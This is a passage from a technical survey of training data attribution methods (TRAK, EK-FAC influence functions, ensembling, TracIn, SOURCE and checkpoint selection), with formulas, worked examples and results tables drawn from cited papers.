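These savings don't help if the effect at half the data differs from the effect we want to measure. The two can differ, as with the three identical images, each of which matters when the other two are absent but not in the full dataset. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a poisoning experiment on CIFAR-10, where randomly removing up to half of the training data did not change the model's wrong answer. Individual poisoned images affected the answer only in smaller subsets, so their leave-one-out effects would be close to zero even though together they caused the mistake.

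Larger subsets can work better for unusual queries. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that if a correct answer depends on just a few training images, small subsets will usually lack most of them, and the estimates will spread their effect over many other images. Larger subsets can identify those few images more precisely. In their examples, datamodels estimated from 10% and 50% subsets sometimes ranked different training images highest for the same query.

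Some evidence suggests that effects estimated on smaller subsets carry over to the full dataset. Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in their high-influence pairs from the full CIFAR-100 training set, and accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels fitted to models trained on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set to predict the effect of removing 10 to 1,280 chosen images from the full set. Their predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. But both experiments removed groups of images, and the correlation pools groups of very different sizes, so neither shows that the estimate for a typical single image is accurate for the full dataset.

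Larger subsets give effects closer to those in the full dataset, but if the outputs vary equally at both sizes, subsets of 95% of the data need about five times as many runs as subsets of 50% to reach the same standard error. Estimating the large effects at two smaller fractions, such as 50% and 75%, takes fewer runs and can show whether those effects depend strongly on the amount of data.

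## Averaging gradient-based scores over several trained models

Retraining on random subsets takes thousands of runs because each trained model gives only one output per query. A gradient-based method can score every training example from a single model, so it needs far fewer runs, but its scores change from one model to the next. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of several models, compute the scores on each, and combine them. Two common scoring methods are TRAK and influence functions with the EK-FAC approximation.

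### TRAK step by step

Park and colleagues built TRAK on logistic regression, a simple classifier. Statisticians already had a good formula for how leaving out one training example affects it. TRAK measures the model's output as the log-odds of the correct class, $f = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives that class. The method has five steps.

1. Approximate the trained network by a straight line around its final weights $\theta^*$, so that $f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\theta^*) + \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^*)\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)$. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels or words.
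2. Shorten each gradient from millions of numbers to $k$ numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix $P$, which gives the features $\phi(z) = P^\top\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^*)$. This random projection roughly preserves dot products between gradients.
3. Stack the features of all the training examples as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and score example $z_i$ for query $q$ with the logistic-regression formula:

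$$s(z_i,q) = \phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-\pi_i)$$

4. Repeat this for $M$ models, each with its own random half of the training data and its own projection, and combine the results.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those smaller than that amount to exactly zero.

In the third step, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian in an influence function. It has only $k\times k$ entries, about 4 million for $k = 2{,}048$, whereas the full matrix for a network with 5 million weights would have 25 trillion. The factor $1-\pi_i$ is the probability the model assigns to wrong answers on $z_i$. An example that the model already classifies correctly and confidently has little effect on the weights, so this factor makes its score small.

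Park and colleagues tested the parts of the formula on the cat and dog classes of CIFAR-10. Removing the inverse matrix lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056, while removing only the factor $1-\pi_i$ lowered it to 0.391. The last step helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks.

They train on random halves to approximate the average effect of an example over many subsets, which is also what datamodels estimate. This matters most for duplicated data, because some halves contain only one copy of an image, so the image's effect can be detected. Strictly, the formula covers only examples the model trained on, but they got slightly better results when each model scored the whole training set.

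### Averaging factors or finished scores

For a given example and query, write $a_m$ for the part of model $m$'s score that comes from gradients and $b_m$ for its factor $1-\pi_i$. The obvious way to combine the models is to average the finished scores $a_m b_m$. TRAK instead averages each factor over the models and multiplies the two averages. The results differ by the covariance of the factors across models:

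$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m a_m b_m = \bar a\,\bar b + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

Suppose one model trained on an image and has $a = 4$ and $b = 0.1$, while another did not train on it and has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. Their scores $ab$ are 0.4 and 0.5, which average to 0.45. Averaging each factor before multiplying gives $2.5\times 0.3 = 0.75$.

On the two-class data, averaging the factors first gave an LDS of 0.499, compared with 0.416 for averaging finished scores. Park and colleagues chose to average the factors first mainly for numerical stability, but training each model on a random half of the data may be another reason to do so. Averaging finished scores weights each model's gradient part by its $b_m$, which is usually larger for models that did not train on the example. The formula fits those models least well. Averaging the factors separately weights every model's gradient part equally.

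Combining the models even earlier works badly. Park and colleagues averaged the tables of gradient dot products over all the models, then computed a single set of scores, and got an LDS of only 0.120.

Vary and colleagues average the factors within groups of up to 20 models, then average the groups' finished scores. A paper's ensemble size may therefore count either groups or models, so it helps to check which before comparing sizes across papers.

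### Influence functions with EK-FAC

An influence function needs the inverse of the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian, $G+\lambda I$. EK-FAC makes this feasible by assuming a simple structure for $G$:

1. Treat the layers of the network as independent, so that each layer has its own block of $G$.
2. Within a layer, treat the inputs $x$ and the gradients $\delta$ at the outputs as independent. Two small matrices, the averages of $xx^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$, then describe the whole block.
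3. Find the eigenvectors of the two small matrices (the directions that each matrix only stretches or shrinks). Combining them in pairs gives a set of directions for the layer's weights.
4. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions, and use it as the curvature $\Lambda_j$ in that direction.
5. To apply the inverse to a gradient, split the gradient into these directions, divide each component by $\Lambda_j+\lambda$, and put the components back together.

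For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full block would have about 348 billion entries. The two small matrices have about 1.2 million between them.

Each model in the ensemble needs its own gradients and curvature, and the combined score is the plain average of the models' scores, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \hat I(z,q;\xi_m)$. Averaging the gradients themselves would make little sense, because the same weight can serve different functions in two separately trained networks. Vary and colleagues train every model on the full dataset. They estimate each model's curvature using fresh labels sampled from its predictions, so averaging the scores also reduces the noise from this sampling.

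EK-FAC's assumptions also cause errors that averaging over models cannot remove. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compared EK-FAC on language models with a slower solver that does not make these assumptions, and found an agreement score of only 0.612.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this error with a method called ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it over a few hundred steps, using curvature measured on small batches of data. Influence functions computed this way had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over models often raised it to 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, which makes extra assumptions about the convolutional layers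 used in image networks.

Averaging also helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. This makes sense if each method's error has a part shared across models and a part that varies between them. Better curvature estimates shrink the shared part, so more of the remaining error is the varying part, which averaging can remove.

### How accuracy grows with the number of models

Park and colleagues reported the following results for TRAK in 2023, with datamodels for comparison. The number of trained models is in brackets.

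| Task | TRAK, smaller ensemble | TRAK, 100 models | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class CIFAR | 0.203 (5) | 0.516 | 0.162 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.413 | 0.199 (5,000) |
| BERT on question–sentence pairs | 0.416 (10) | 0.589 | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet | – | 0.188 | 0.145 (30,000) |

With enough further runs, datamodels can do better than TRAK.

On two-class CIFAR, a single model had an LDS of only 0.096. If the models' errors are independent and much larger than the signal, averaging $M$ models multiplies the correlation by nearly $\sqrt M$. For five models that gives 0.21, close to the measured 0.203. The same rule would give 0.96 for 100 models, but the measured value was about half that, so the gains had slowed well before then. (The rule is only approximate here, since TRAK does not average finished scores.)

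Averaging over many models does not make a weak method accurate. TracIn averaged over 100 models had an LDS of 0.056 on the same two-class data, lower than TRAK's LDS from one model. Yet TracIn's averaged rankings were very repeatable in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiments.

Recent results on language models are harder to compare. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and got an LDS of 0.464 from EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and reported 0.257 for EK-FAC on one model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports 0.221 for EK-FAC on a fine-tuned 14-million-parameter model, apparently without averaging.

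The two experiments used different training settings, so the 0.257 and 0.464 scores don't differ only because of averaging. The experiments may also have had different targets. MAGIC scored 0.983 in Quirke and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the retrained models shared their random choices. If so, the target was one run's outputs, whereas Vary and colleagues averaged the outputs of five runs. Quirke and colleagues do recommend averaging over several training runs when accuracy matters.

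Some large errors in language-model attribution come from the design of the score. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-parameter model invented facts and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents that stated them. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the share EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues averaged these success rates over three training seeds but did not combine the scores themselves, so the experiment does not test ensembles.

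They traced much of the problem to two choices. The first was averaging over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a document, which dilutes the signal from the few that state the fact. The second was using the gradient of the usual loss, which contains the factor $1-\pi$ and so nearly removes the contribution of tokens that the model predicts confidently. When they switched to the log-odds gradient in one model and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the share of supporting documents found by the gradient dot product rose from 0.01 to 1.00 without an ensemble.

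The same factor $1-\pi$ improved TRAK's LDS in Park and colleagues' experiments, so whether to keep it seems to depend on the task. It is worth testing the scores with and without it before training more models.

### Ensembles that need less training

Training the models usually takes most of the compute for an ensemble. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* tested two ways to get several ensemble members from one trained model (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

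Their dropout ensemble works as follows:

1. Train $I$ models in the usual way.
2. Keep dropout on during scoring, so that a random 10% of the units in certain layers are off.
3. Compute the scores for each model under $D$ different random masks.
4. Combine all $I\times D$ sets of scores.

For TRAK, they also tried using the masks only for the factor $1-\pi_i$, which requires no gradients. This was about as accurate and roughly halved the scoring time.

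Their other method uses LoRA adapters. An adapter leaves a trained weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a $512\times512$ matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 8,192 weights to train instead of 262,144. They train each of $I$ base models for ten epochs, then train $L$ adapters on top of it for ten more, each on a different random half of the data. Each base model combined with one of its adapters is one member of the ensemble.

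Deng and colleagues used 5,000 training examples in each experiment. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST digits, a similar network and a ResNet-9 on two-class CIFAR, and a 13-million-weight Music Transformer on piano performances. They measured the LDS with 50 models, each trained on a random half of the training examples.

| Data | Smaller ensemble | Independent models it roughly matched or beat | Saving |
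|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and two-class CIFAR | 5 models with dropout masks | 25 | 80% of training |
| Piano music | 1 model with dropout masks | 10 | 90% of training |
| Piano music | 1 model with 3 adapters | 5 | 78% of training time, 60% of scoring time, 80% of stored weights |

Dropout masks also improved influence functions and gradient dot products on MNIST, where one model with masks matched ten independent models. The *dattri* library (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a function that switches dropout on for scoring.

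The savings for TRAK may not come from dropout alone, because each dropout pass also used a new random projection. To separate the two effects, Deng and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with new projections but no dropout. The table shows the LDS.

| Scoring passes per model | 1 trained model | 3 trained models | 5 trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 10, new projections only | 0.210 | 0.335 | 0.398 |
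| 10, new projections and dropout | 0.249 | 0.399 | 0.457 |
| 25, new projections only | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25, new projections and dropout | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

With ten passes, about 70% of the improvement on one trained model came from the new projections alone. The independent models in the main comparison had only one projection each, so the reported training savings partly reflect a weak baseline. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of projections per model.

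The savings also don't account for the compute used in scoring. Scoring five models under 25 masks takes 125 gradient passes over the training data, while scoring 25 independent models once takes 25. This hardly matters when training lasts 100 epochs, as it did on MNIST. But for a language model trained for one epoch, a gradient pass over the data takes about as much compute as training, so full dropout scoring would save little or nothing.

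Members that share trained weights have correlated errors, so the gain from averaging them eventually levels off. For example, if a model learned an unusual feature from a photograph, every masked copy of that model will reflect it. In the table, going from 10 to 25 projections on one model raised the LDS only from 0.210 to 0.217. The gain from dropout masks had not levelled off by 25 passes, but using several models still gave a higher LDS. It was 0.316 with 25 masks on one model and 0.399 with 10 masks on each of three models, which took 30 passes instead of 25.

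### Less noise, or a better match to the target?

There are two reasons why averaging might raise the LDS. To separate them, write the score from model $m$ as

$$s_m = \bar\tau + d_m + e_m + B$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the example's expected influence and $d_m$ is the difference between its influence in run $m$ and that expectation. The method's random error is $e_m$, and its bias, which is the same for every model, is $B$. Averaging over independent models shrinks both $d_m$ and $e_m$.

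Reducing $e_m$ improves a score for any purpose, but reducing $d_m$ helps only if the target is expected influence, because $d_m$ is part of the correct answer for model $m$ itself. The LDS usually compares predictions with outputs averaged over several runs, so reducing either term improves it, and a higher LDS does not show which term was reduced.

The projection experiment partly separates $e_m$ from $d_m$. New projections leave the trained model unchanged, so the rise in LDS from 0.122 to 0.217 must come from a smaller $e_m$. Using five models instead of one, with 25 projections each, raised the LDS further to 0.413. That gain could come from $d_m$, or from errors that depend on where the formula is evaluated, such as a poor linear approximation around one model's weights.

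Averaging probably helps partly because the averaged scores match the target better. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that influence functions arise as a limit of unrolled differentiation when the aim is to predict how the distribution of outputs depends on the data. Their derivation does not assume that the loss has a single lowest point, so there is reason to expect influence functions to be somewhat informative about the average over runs, even in networks where the classical derivation fails.

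One could measure the two parts by scoring a model alone and with an ensemble, then checking both sets of scores against retraining that reuses that model's random choices. If the ensemble scores predict the average over runs better than the single-model scores do, but predict this model worse, the gain comes mostly from removing $d_m$. Anyone explaining a single deployed classifier should therefore be careful with ensembles. Repeated projections and better curvature estimates on the deployed model reduce the method's error without mixing in other models' influences.

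### Choosing an ensemble

Estimating expected influence first requires choosing whether to train the models on the full dataset or on random subsets. Models trained on the full dataset suit questions about removing a few examples from it, and they may already exist. Random halves suit data with many duplicates and match the subsets that the LDS normally uses. Scores from halves can still be useful for the full dataset. For example, Park and colleagues used TRAK scores from 100 models to find training images whose removal from the full CIFAR-10 set would make a retrained classifier misclassify a given test image. The scores worked about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models.

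The number of models needed depends on how noisy the scores are. Five to ten are a reasonable start for TRAK or EK-FAC, since Park and colleagues' five-model ensemble had twice the LDS of a single model. The available compute limits how many are practical. On one GPU, TRAK took about 20 minutes with 20 models on CIFAR-10 and about two days with 100 models on ImageNet. If training takes much longer than scoring, dropout masks or adapters can produce extra ensemble members from each trained model, but a few independently trained models are still necessary.

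TRAK also requires choosing the projection size $k$ and the number of projections. A larger projection preserves dot products better, but Park and colleagues found that accuracy falls once $k$ becomes too large, perhaps because a smaller projection limits overfitting. The best $k$ rises with the number of models, so it needs retuning when the ensemble grows. Park and colleagues used a $k$ of about 4,000 for the two-class tasks and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. Using several projections per model is worthwhile when scoring takes much less time than training. On MNIST, ten projections gave nearly all the benefit of 25.

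To decide when to stop adding models, one can split the ensemble into two halves, average the scores within each, and compare the two rankings. Their agreement is a cautious estimate of how well the full ensemble's ranking would repeat, because each half contains fewer models. If retrained models are available for measuring the LDS, Vary and colleagues' method can forecast the accuracy of a larger ensemble, often from only two members. If the halves agree well but the LDS is still low, more models will help little, and the compute is better used to estimate curvature more accurately or to try a different loss.

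## Using checkpoints from a single training run

Someone with only one trained model may still have several checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved during training. They can use these checkpoints to add up an example's effects over the run, to sample models similar to the final one, or to estimate how an early update affects the final weights. All three methods use gradients from the checkpoints, but each estimates a different quantity.

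### Adding up an example's effects with TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up how much the query's loss falls at each update that uses a given training example. If every update uses only one example, the exact falls for all the examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over the run.

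To a first approximation, the fall at one update is the learning rate times the gradient dot product. When updates use batches of $b$ examples, this gives

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at update $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Few people save the weights at every update, so the practical version uses $K$ checkpoints:

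$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\nabla L(q;\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_k)$$

This version drops the constant $1/b$ and assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints. It also ignores the order of the examples, so two identical photographs get the same score even if the run used one early and the other late. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement in one sense, because another run would use a different order.

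Here is the calculation for a hypothetical network with two weights and three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Example's gradient | Query's gradient | Dot product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | 5 | +0.50 |
| Middle | 0.1 | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −3 | −0.30 |
| Late | 0.01 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | +0.01 |

The score is 0.21, so the example helped overall, although it was harmful in the middle of training.

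Even an exact TracIn score can differ greatly from the effect of removing the example. The earlier toy model, in which each update moves a prediction halfway to a target, shows why. Suppose the query's correct value is 2 and its loss is half the squared error. Example A has target 1, example B has target 3, and the prediction starts at 0.

| Order | Fall in loss at A's update | Fall in loss at B's update | Loss without A minus loss with A |
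|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.875 | 1.094 | +0.094 |
| B, then A | −0.156 | 1.875 | −0.156 |

When A comes first, its exact TracIn score is about nine times its removal effect. Without A, B's update would have lowered the loss by 1.875 instead of 1.094, making up for most of A's contribution. TracIn measures how much an example's own updates change the loss during the run. It does not follow how those updates affect later ones, so it can be a poor guide to what would happen without the example.

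To test whether TracIn could find wrong labels, Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the training images by each image's influence on its own loss. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. The ranking depended on the checkpoint, however. Mislabelled deer and frogs were more prominent at the 30th checkpoint and mislabelled trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

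### Late checkpoints as samples of similar models

Late in training, the weights often keep moving while the loss barely changes. One can treat the last $K$ checkpoints as approximate samples from a distribution of similar models, and average any attribution score $s$ over them:

$$\bar s(z,q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(z,q;\theta_k)$$

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* used the last five checkpoints of each run in this way. It also points out that averaging gradient dot products over checkpoints is equivalent to TracIn. At a constant learning rate, the two differ only by a constant factor. But TracIn needs checkpoints from the whole run to account for the total change in loss, while sampling needs checkpoints from a period when the model is no longer changing systematically.

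The earlier variance formula implies that averaging more checkpoints from one run cannot reduce the variation between runs, because they all share the same starting weights.

Park and colleagues found that adding more epochs from a single run to TracIn hardly improved the LDS, but averaging over independently trained models did. With TRAK on CIFAR-10, however, they found that 100 checkpoints from late in training, several from each run, worked about as well as 100 independently trained models. These results are compatible because the TRAK checkpoints still came from several runs.

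Vary and colleagues first combine the checkpoints within each run into one TracIn score, then average these scores over runs. They used 20 runs with five checkpoints each for the BERT task, and ten runs with six checkpoints each for GPT-2.

Averaging over time can also change what the score estimates. If an example's score is +0.5 at an early checkpoint and −0.3 at the final one, the average of +0.1 describes neither model. Rege argues that an attribution question is incomplete until it specifies whether the target is the final model or a checkpoint, and averaging over the whole run can hide that choice.

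### Approximating the whole run with SOURCE

Estimating the effect of removing an example requires following the change in the weights through every later update. In plain gradient descent, an update with learning rate $\eta$ and Hessian $H$ multiplies a small change in the weights by $I-\eta H$. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SOURCE, a method that approximates the product of these factors from a few checkpoints.

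1. Divide the run into $L$ segments, each with one or more checkpoints.
2. In segment $\ell$, average the example's gradient over the checkpoints to get $\bar g_\ell$, and the Hessian to get $\bar H_\ell$. In practice, EK-FAC approximates the Hessian.
3. Let $a_\ell$ be the average learning rate times the number of updates in the segment. Estimate how far removing the example shifts the weights by the end of the segment. Apart from a factor $1/n$, this is

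$$\bar r_\ell = \big(I-e^{-a_\ell\bar H_\ell}\big)\bar H_\ell^{-1}\bar g_\ell$$

4. Carry this shift through each later segment by multiplying it by $\bar S_\ell = e^{-a_\ell\bar H_\ell}$ for that segment.
5. Add up the results and multiply by the query's gradient at the final weights $\theta_T$:

$$\hat\tau(z,q) = \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(q;\theta_T)^\top\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar S_L\cdots\bar S_{\ell+1}\,\bar r_\ell$$

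In a direction with curvature $c$, the matrix exponential in step 4 multiplies the shift by $e^{-a_\ell c}$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 updates, $a_\ell = 10$, so a later segment leaves about 0.005% of the shift when $c = 1$ and about 90% when $c = 0.01$. Early examples can therefore have lasting effects mainly in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

With a single segment, the formula is close to an influence function with damping $1/a_\ell$. SOURCE therefore sets the damping using the length of training and the learning rate, whereas people usually have to tune it by hand. The derivation assumes that the gradients and Hessians have the same mean throughout a segment and are independent from one update to the next. Using more segments makes the first assumption more realistic but takes more compute. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments, which takes about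 six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions.

Bae and colleagues define SOURCE's target as an average over the composition of the batches, with the starting weights held fixed. This differs from both kinds of influence defined earlier, and it means that even a perfect SOURCE score describes the average effect for only one starting point. To cover other starting points, they average the final scores over several runs. Averaging over ten runs greatly improved the LDS, and the averaged SOURCE scores had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10.

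SOURCE is most useful where the assumptions behind influence functions clearly fail. Bae and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs on data with many wrong labels or target values, and found that SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn. They also trained networks on one dataset and then on another, and asked how the first dataset affected the final model. SOURCE can treat the two stages as separate segments, but TRAK and influence functions have to pool the data. In these settings, SOURCE scores from one run usually beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

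### Influence depends on when training uses an example

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask how the final model would change if an example were missing from just one update, with the rest of the run unchanged. For an example used at update $s$, they approximate the change in the query's loss by

$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q;\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla L(z;\theta_s)$$

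where $H_t$ is the Hessian for the batch at update $t$, and later updates multiply on the left. Everything after the query's gradient is the example's "data value embedding", which one can compute once and reuse for every query.

An early example loses influence when later examples have similar gradients, because the later ones would have taught the model much the same thing without it. For instance, a text about quantum computing keeps more influence if few other texts on the topic follow it. This loss of influence is different from the model forgetting what it learned from the text.

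Wang and colleagues estimated these effects for Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of a large text collection. After adjusting for the learning rate, the average influence on the final model was very high at the start of training, fell and stayed low for a long period, and then rose gradually until the end.

Carefully selecting batches only in the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting them throughout training, and took less than a fifth of the compute. Selecting them only during the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit.

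The top-ranked example can also change. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs. Their query was an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game. After the first epoch, the highest-scoring passage was about war history. After the second and third, it was the training passage that the query copied.

### Influence can change sign

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) showed that the same training example can help with a query at one stage of learning and hurt at another. In one experiment, a two-layer linear network was trained to predict the features of animals and plants. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds. Training on a dog helped the network learn about a sparrow in the first stage, since both are animals, but hurt while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds.

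They confirmed this pattern by retraining without the dog and comparing the sparrow's loss at each point in training. They also removed examples for only short periods, and the effects were largest when the removal coincided with the predicted peak in influence.

For language models, they used Bayesian influence functions, which sample weights near a checkpoint and measure how the losses on two pieces of text vary together. In the Pythia models, the estimated scores suggested that training on opening delimiters, such as brackets, improved predictions of closing ones very early in training, and vice versa, but this relationship soon reversed. The influence between repeated patterns began to grow around update 128, peaked around update 30,000 and then fell. This matches earlier findings about when these models learn to continue repeated patterns. In a small language model, giving such patterns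 more weight just as this ability began to form sped up its development more than doing so earlier. That experiment supports the idea that timing matters, but the only evidence for the delimiter reversal is the estimated scores.

Wang and colleagues vary when in training they leave out the example, and always measure the final model. In their main retraining test, Lee and colleagues leave out the example throughout training and vary when they measure the query. A sign change in that test means that the example's effect on the query depends on when training stops. It does not by itself show that using the example early helps the final model while using it late harms it.

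Lee and colleagues also warn that opposite effects can cancel when a method adds up scores over a run. In the TracIn example above, the early +0.50 and the middle −0.30 largely cancel. The total may still describe the cumulative effect well, but an example with a small total may have mattered during part of the run.

### Telling a change over time from noise

A systematic change should recur at the same stage of independent runs, while noise should differ from run to run. One can test for a systematic change by subtracting each run's early score from its late score and comparing the mean difference with its standard error. Suppose four runs give the following differences.

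| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example P | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.75 | 0.06 |
| Example Q | −0.8 | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.05 | 0.41 |

P's score falls in every run, so averaging its early and late scores would hide a real change. Q's score changes just as much within each run, but in no consistent direction.

Runs may reach the same stage after different numbers of updates, so it is better to match them by what the model can do than by update number. For example, they can be matched at the point where each model first separates mammals from birds. Several neighbouring checkpoints from a single run can show whether a change persists or fluctuates, but not whether it would happen again with different starting weights.

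### Where the errors come from

Deng and colleagues tested methods that follow an example's effect through a run. Their ground truth was the change in the final loss when a replayed run skips the example at one update. They divide the errors into three groups:

- **Configuration:** the formula does not match the actual training procedure, for example because it assumes a different optimiser.
- **Algorithm:** the formula relies on approximations, mainly that small changes have linear effects.
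- **System:** rounding and GPU arithmetic change the result. Retraining has this problem too.

The largest configuration error came from the optimiser. Most formulas assume plain gradient descent, but people usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Removing an example changes these averages and therefore the size of later updates. Deng and colleagues' method, AdamW-influence, tracks changes in the weights and both averages, which takes about three times as much compute and working memory.

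The table gives the Spearman correlation with the ground truth at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Modelling AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
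| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Modelling AdamW helped in every case, although a large percentage gain can still leave a low correlation. The convolutional network's correlation rose sixfold at the higher learning rate, but only to 0.090. For GPT-2, modelling the correct optimiser turned a weak ranking into a fairly accurate one.

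Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of updates left after the example was removed. Near the end of a run, the method ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the MNIST networks.

This casts some doubt on the high early influence that Wang and colleagues estimated for Pythia. Their formula uses plain gradient descent in place of Adam, and the linear approximation is least accurate for early updates because the most training follows them. Their data-selection experiment is stronger evidence that the early period matters, because it compared the performance of trained models and did not use these scores to choose the data.

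Deng and colleagues' results suggest that the formula should match the optimiser, and that scores over short stretches of training deserve more trust than scores over a whole run, especially at high learning rates. For choosing data during training, they recommend looking only a few updates ahead, and further ahead when the learning rate is low. On MNIST, the best horizon was 5 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. They also derive a formula that estimates the error of each score without retraining. In tests on MNIST networks, its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so they can help identify scores that need checking.

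Their tests cover short runs and models of up to about one billion parameters, and the ground truth is specific to one run.

### Choosing checkpoints and testing the choice

The right checkpoints depend on their purpose.

| Purpose | Checkpoints to use | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|
| Account for the fall in loss over a run (TracIn) | Throughout training, more often where the loss falls quickly | Add the scores, weighted by learning rate |
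| Sample models similar to the final one | Late in training, after the loss levels off, with gaps between them | Average the scores |
| Estimate the effect of removal on the final model (SOURCE) | Some from every stage, with new segments where the data or learning rate changes | Average gradients and Hessians within segments, then use the SOURCE formula |
| Find out when an example matters | Several before, during and after a change in the model's abilities | Keep the scores separate |

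For TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, and say that checkpoints from after convergence add little because the gradients are tiny. On MNIST, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the scores computed from every update better than the final checkpoint did. But skipping the beginning omits the period in which Wang and colleagues found the highest influence. If early data matter to the question, saving more checkpoints from that period is better than skipping it.

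It is best to choose the checkpoints before looking at the scores, and then repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices. One useful check is to compare scores from alternating sets of checkpoints, such as the odd- and even-numbered ones, which cover the same stages of training. Another is to compare scores from the early and late halves. If the alternating sets disagree, the scores are noisy or change faster than the checkpoints can capture, and more checkpoints may help. If the alternating sets agree but the early and late halves do not, influence probably changed during the run, and the halves should have separate scores.

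For methods that add up contributions $c_k$ from each checkpoint, a simple ratio can detect cancellation:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k c_k\right|}{\sum_k|c_k|}$$

This ratio equals 1 when all the contributions have the same sign and is close to 0 when they nearly cancel. In the TracIn example, it is $0.21/0.81$, or about 0.26. Leaving out the early checkpoint would change the score from +0.21 to −0.29, so anyone reporting that score should also report each checkpoint's contribution.

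## Testing for influence and comparing whole distributions

Averaging over runs can hide differences, just as averaging over checkpoints can. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues illustrate this with two harmful training examples. Removing the first raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run. Removing the second raises accuracy by 1 point, but only in a tenth of runs. The average gain is 0.1 points in both cases, so expected influence cannot distinguish them.

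Someone who plans to retrain once and wants a guaranteed gain should remove the steady example, because removing the occasional one would do nothing nine times out of ten. If they plan to train 20 models and keep the best, they should remove the occasional example instead, since there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 gains the full point.

### Influence as the ease of telling runs apart

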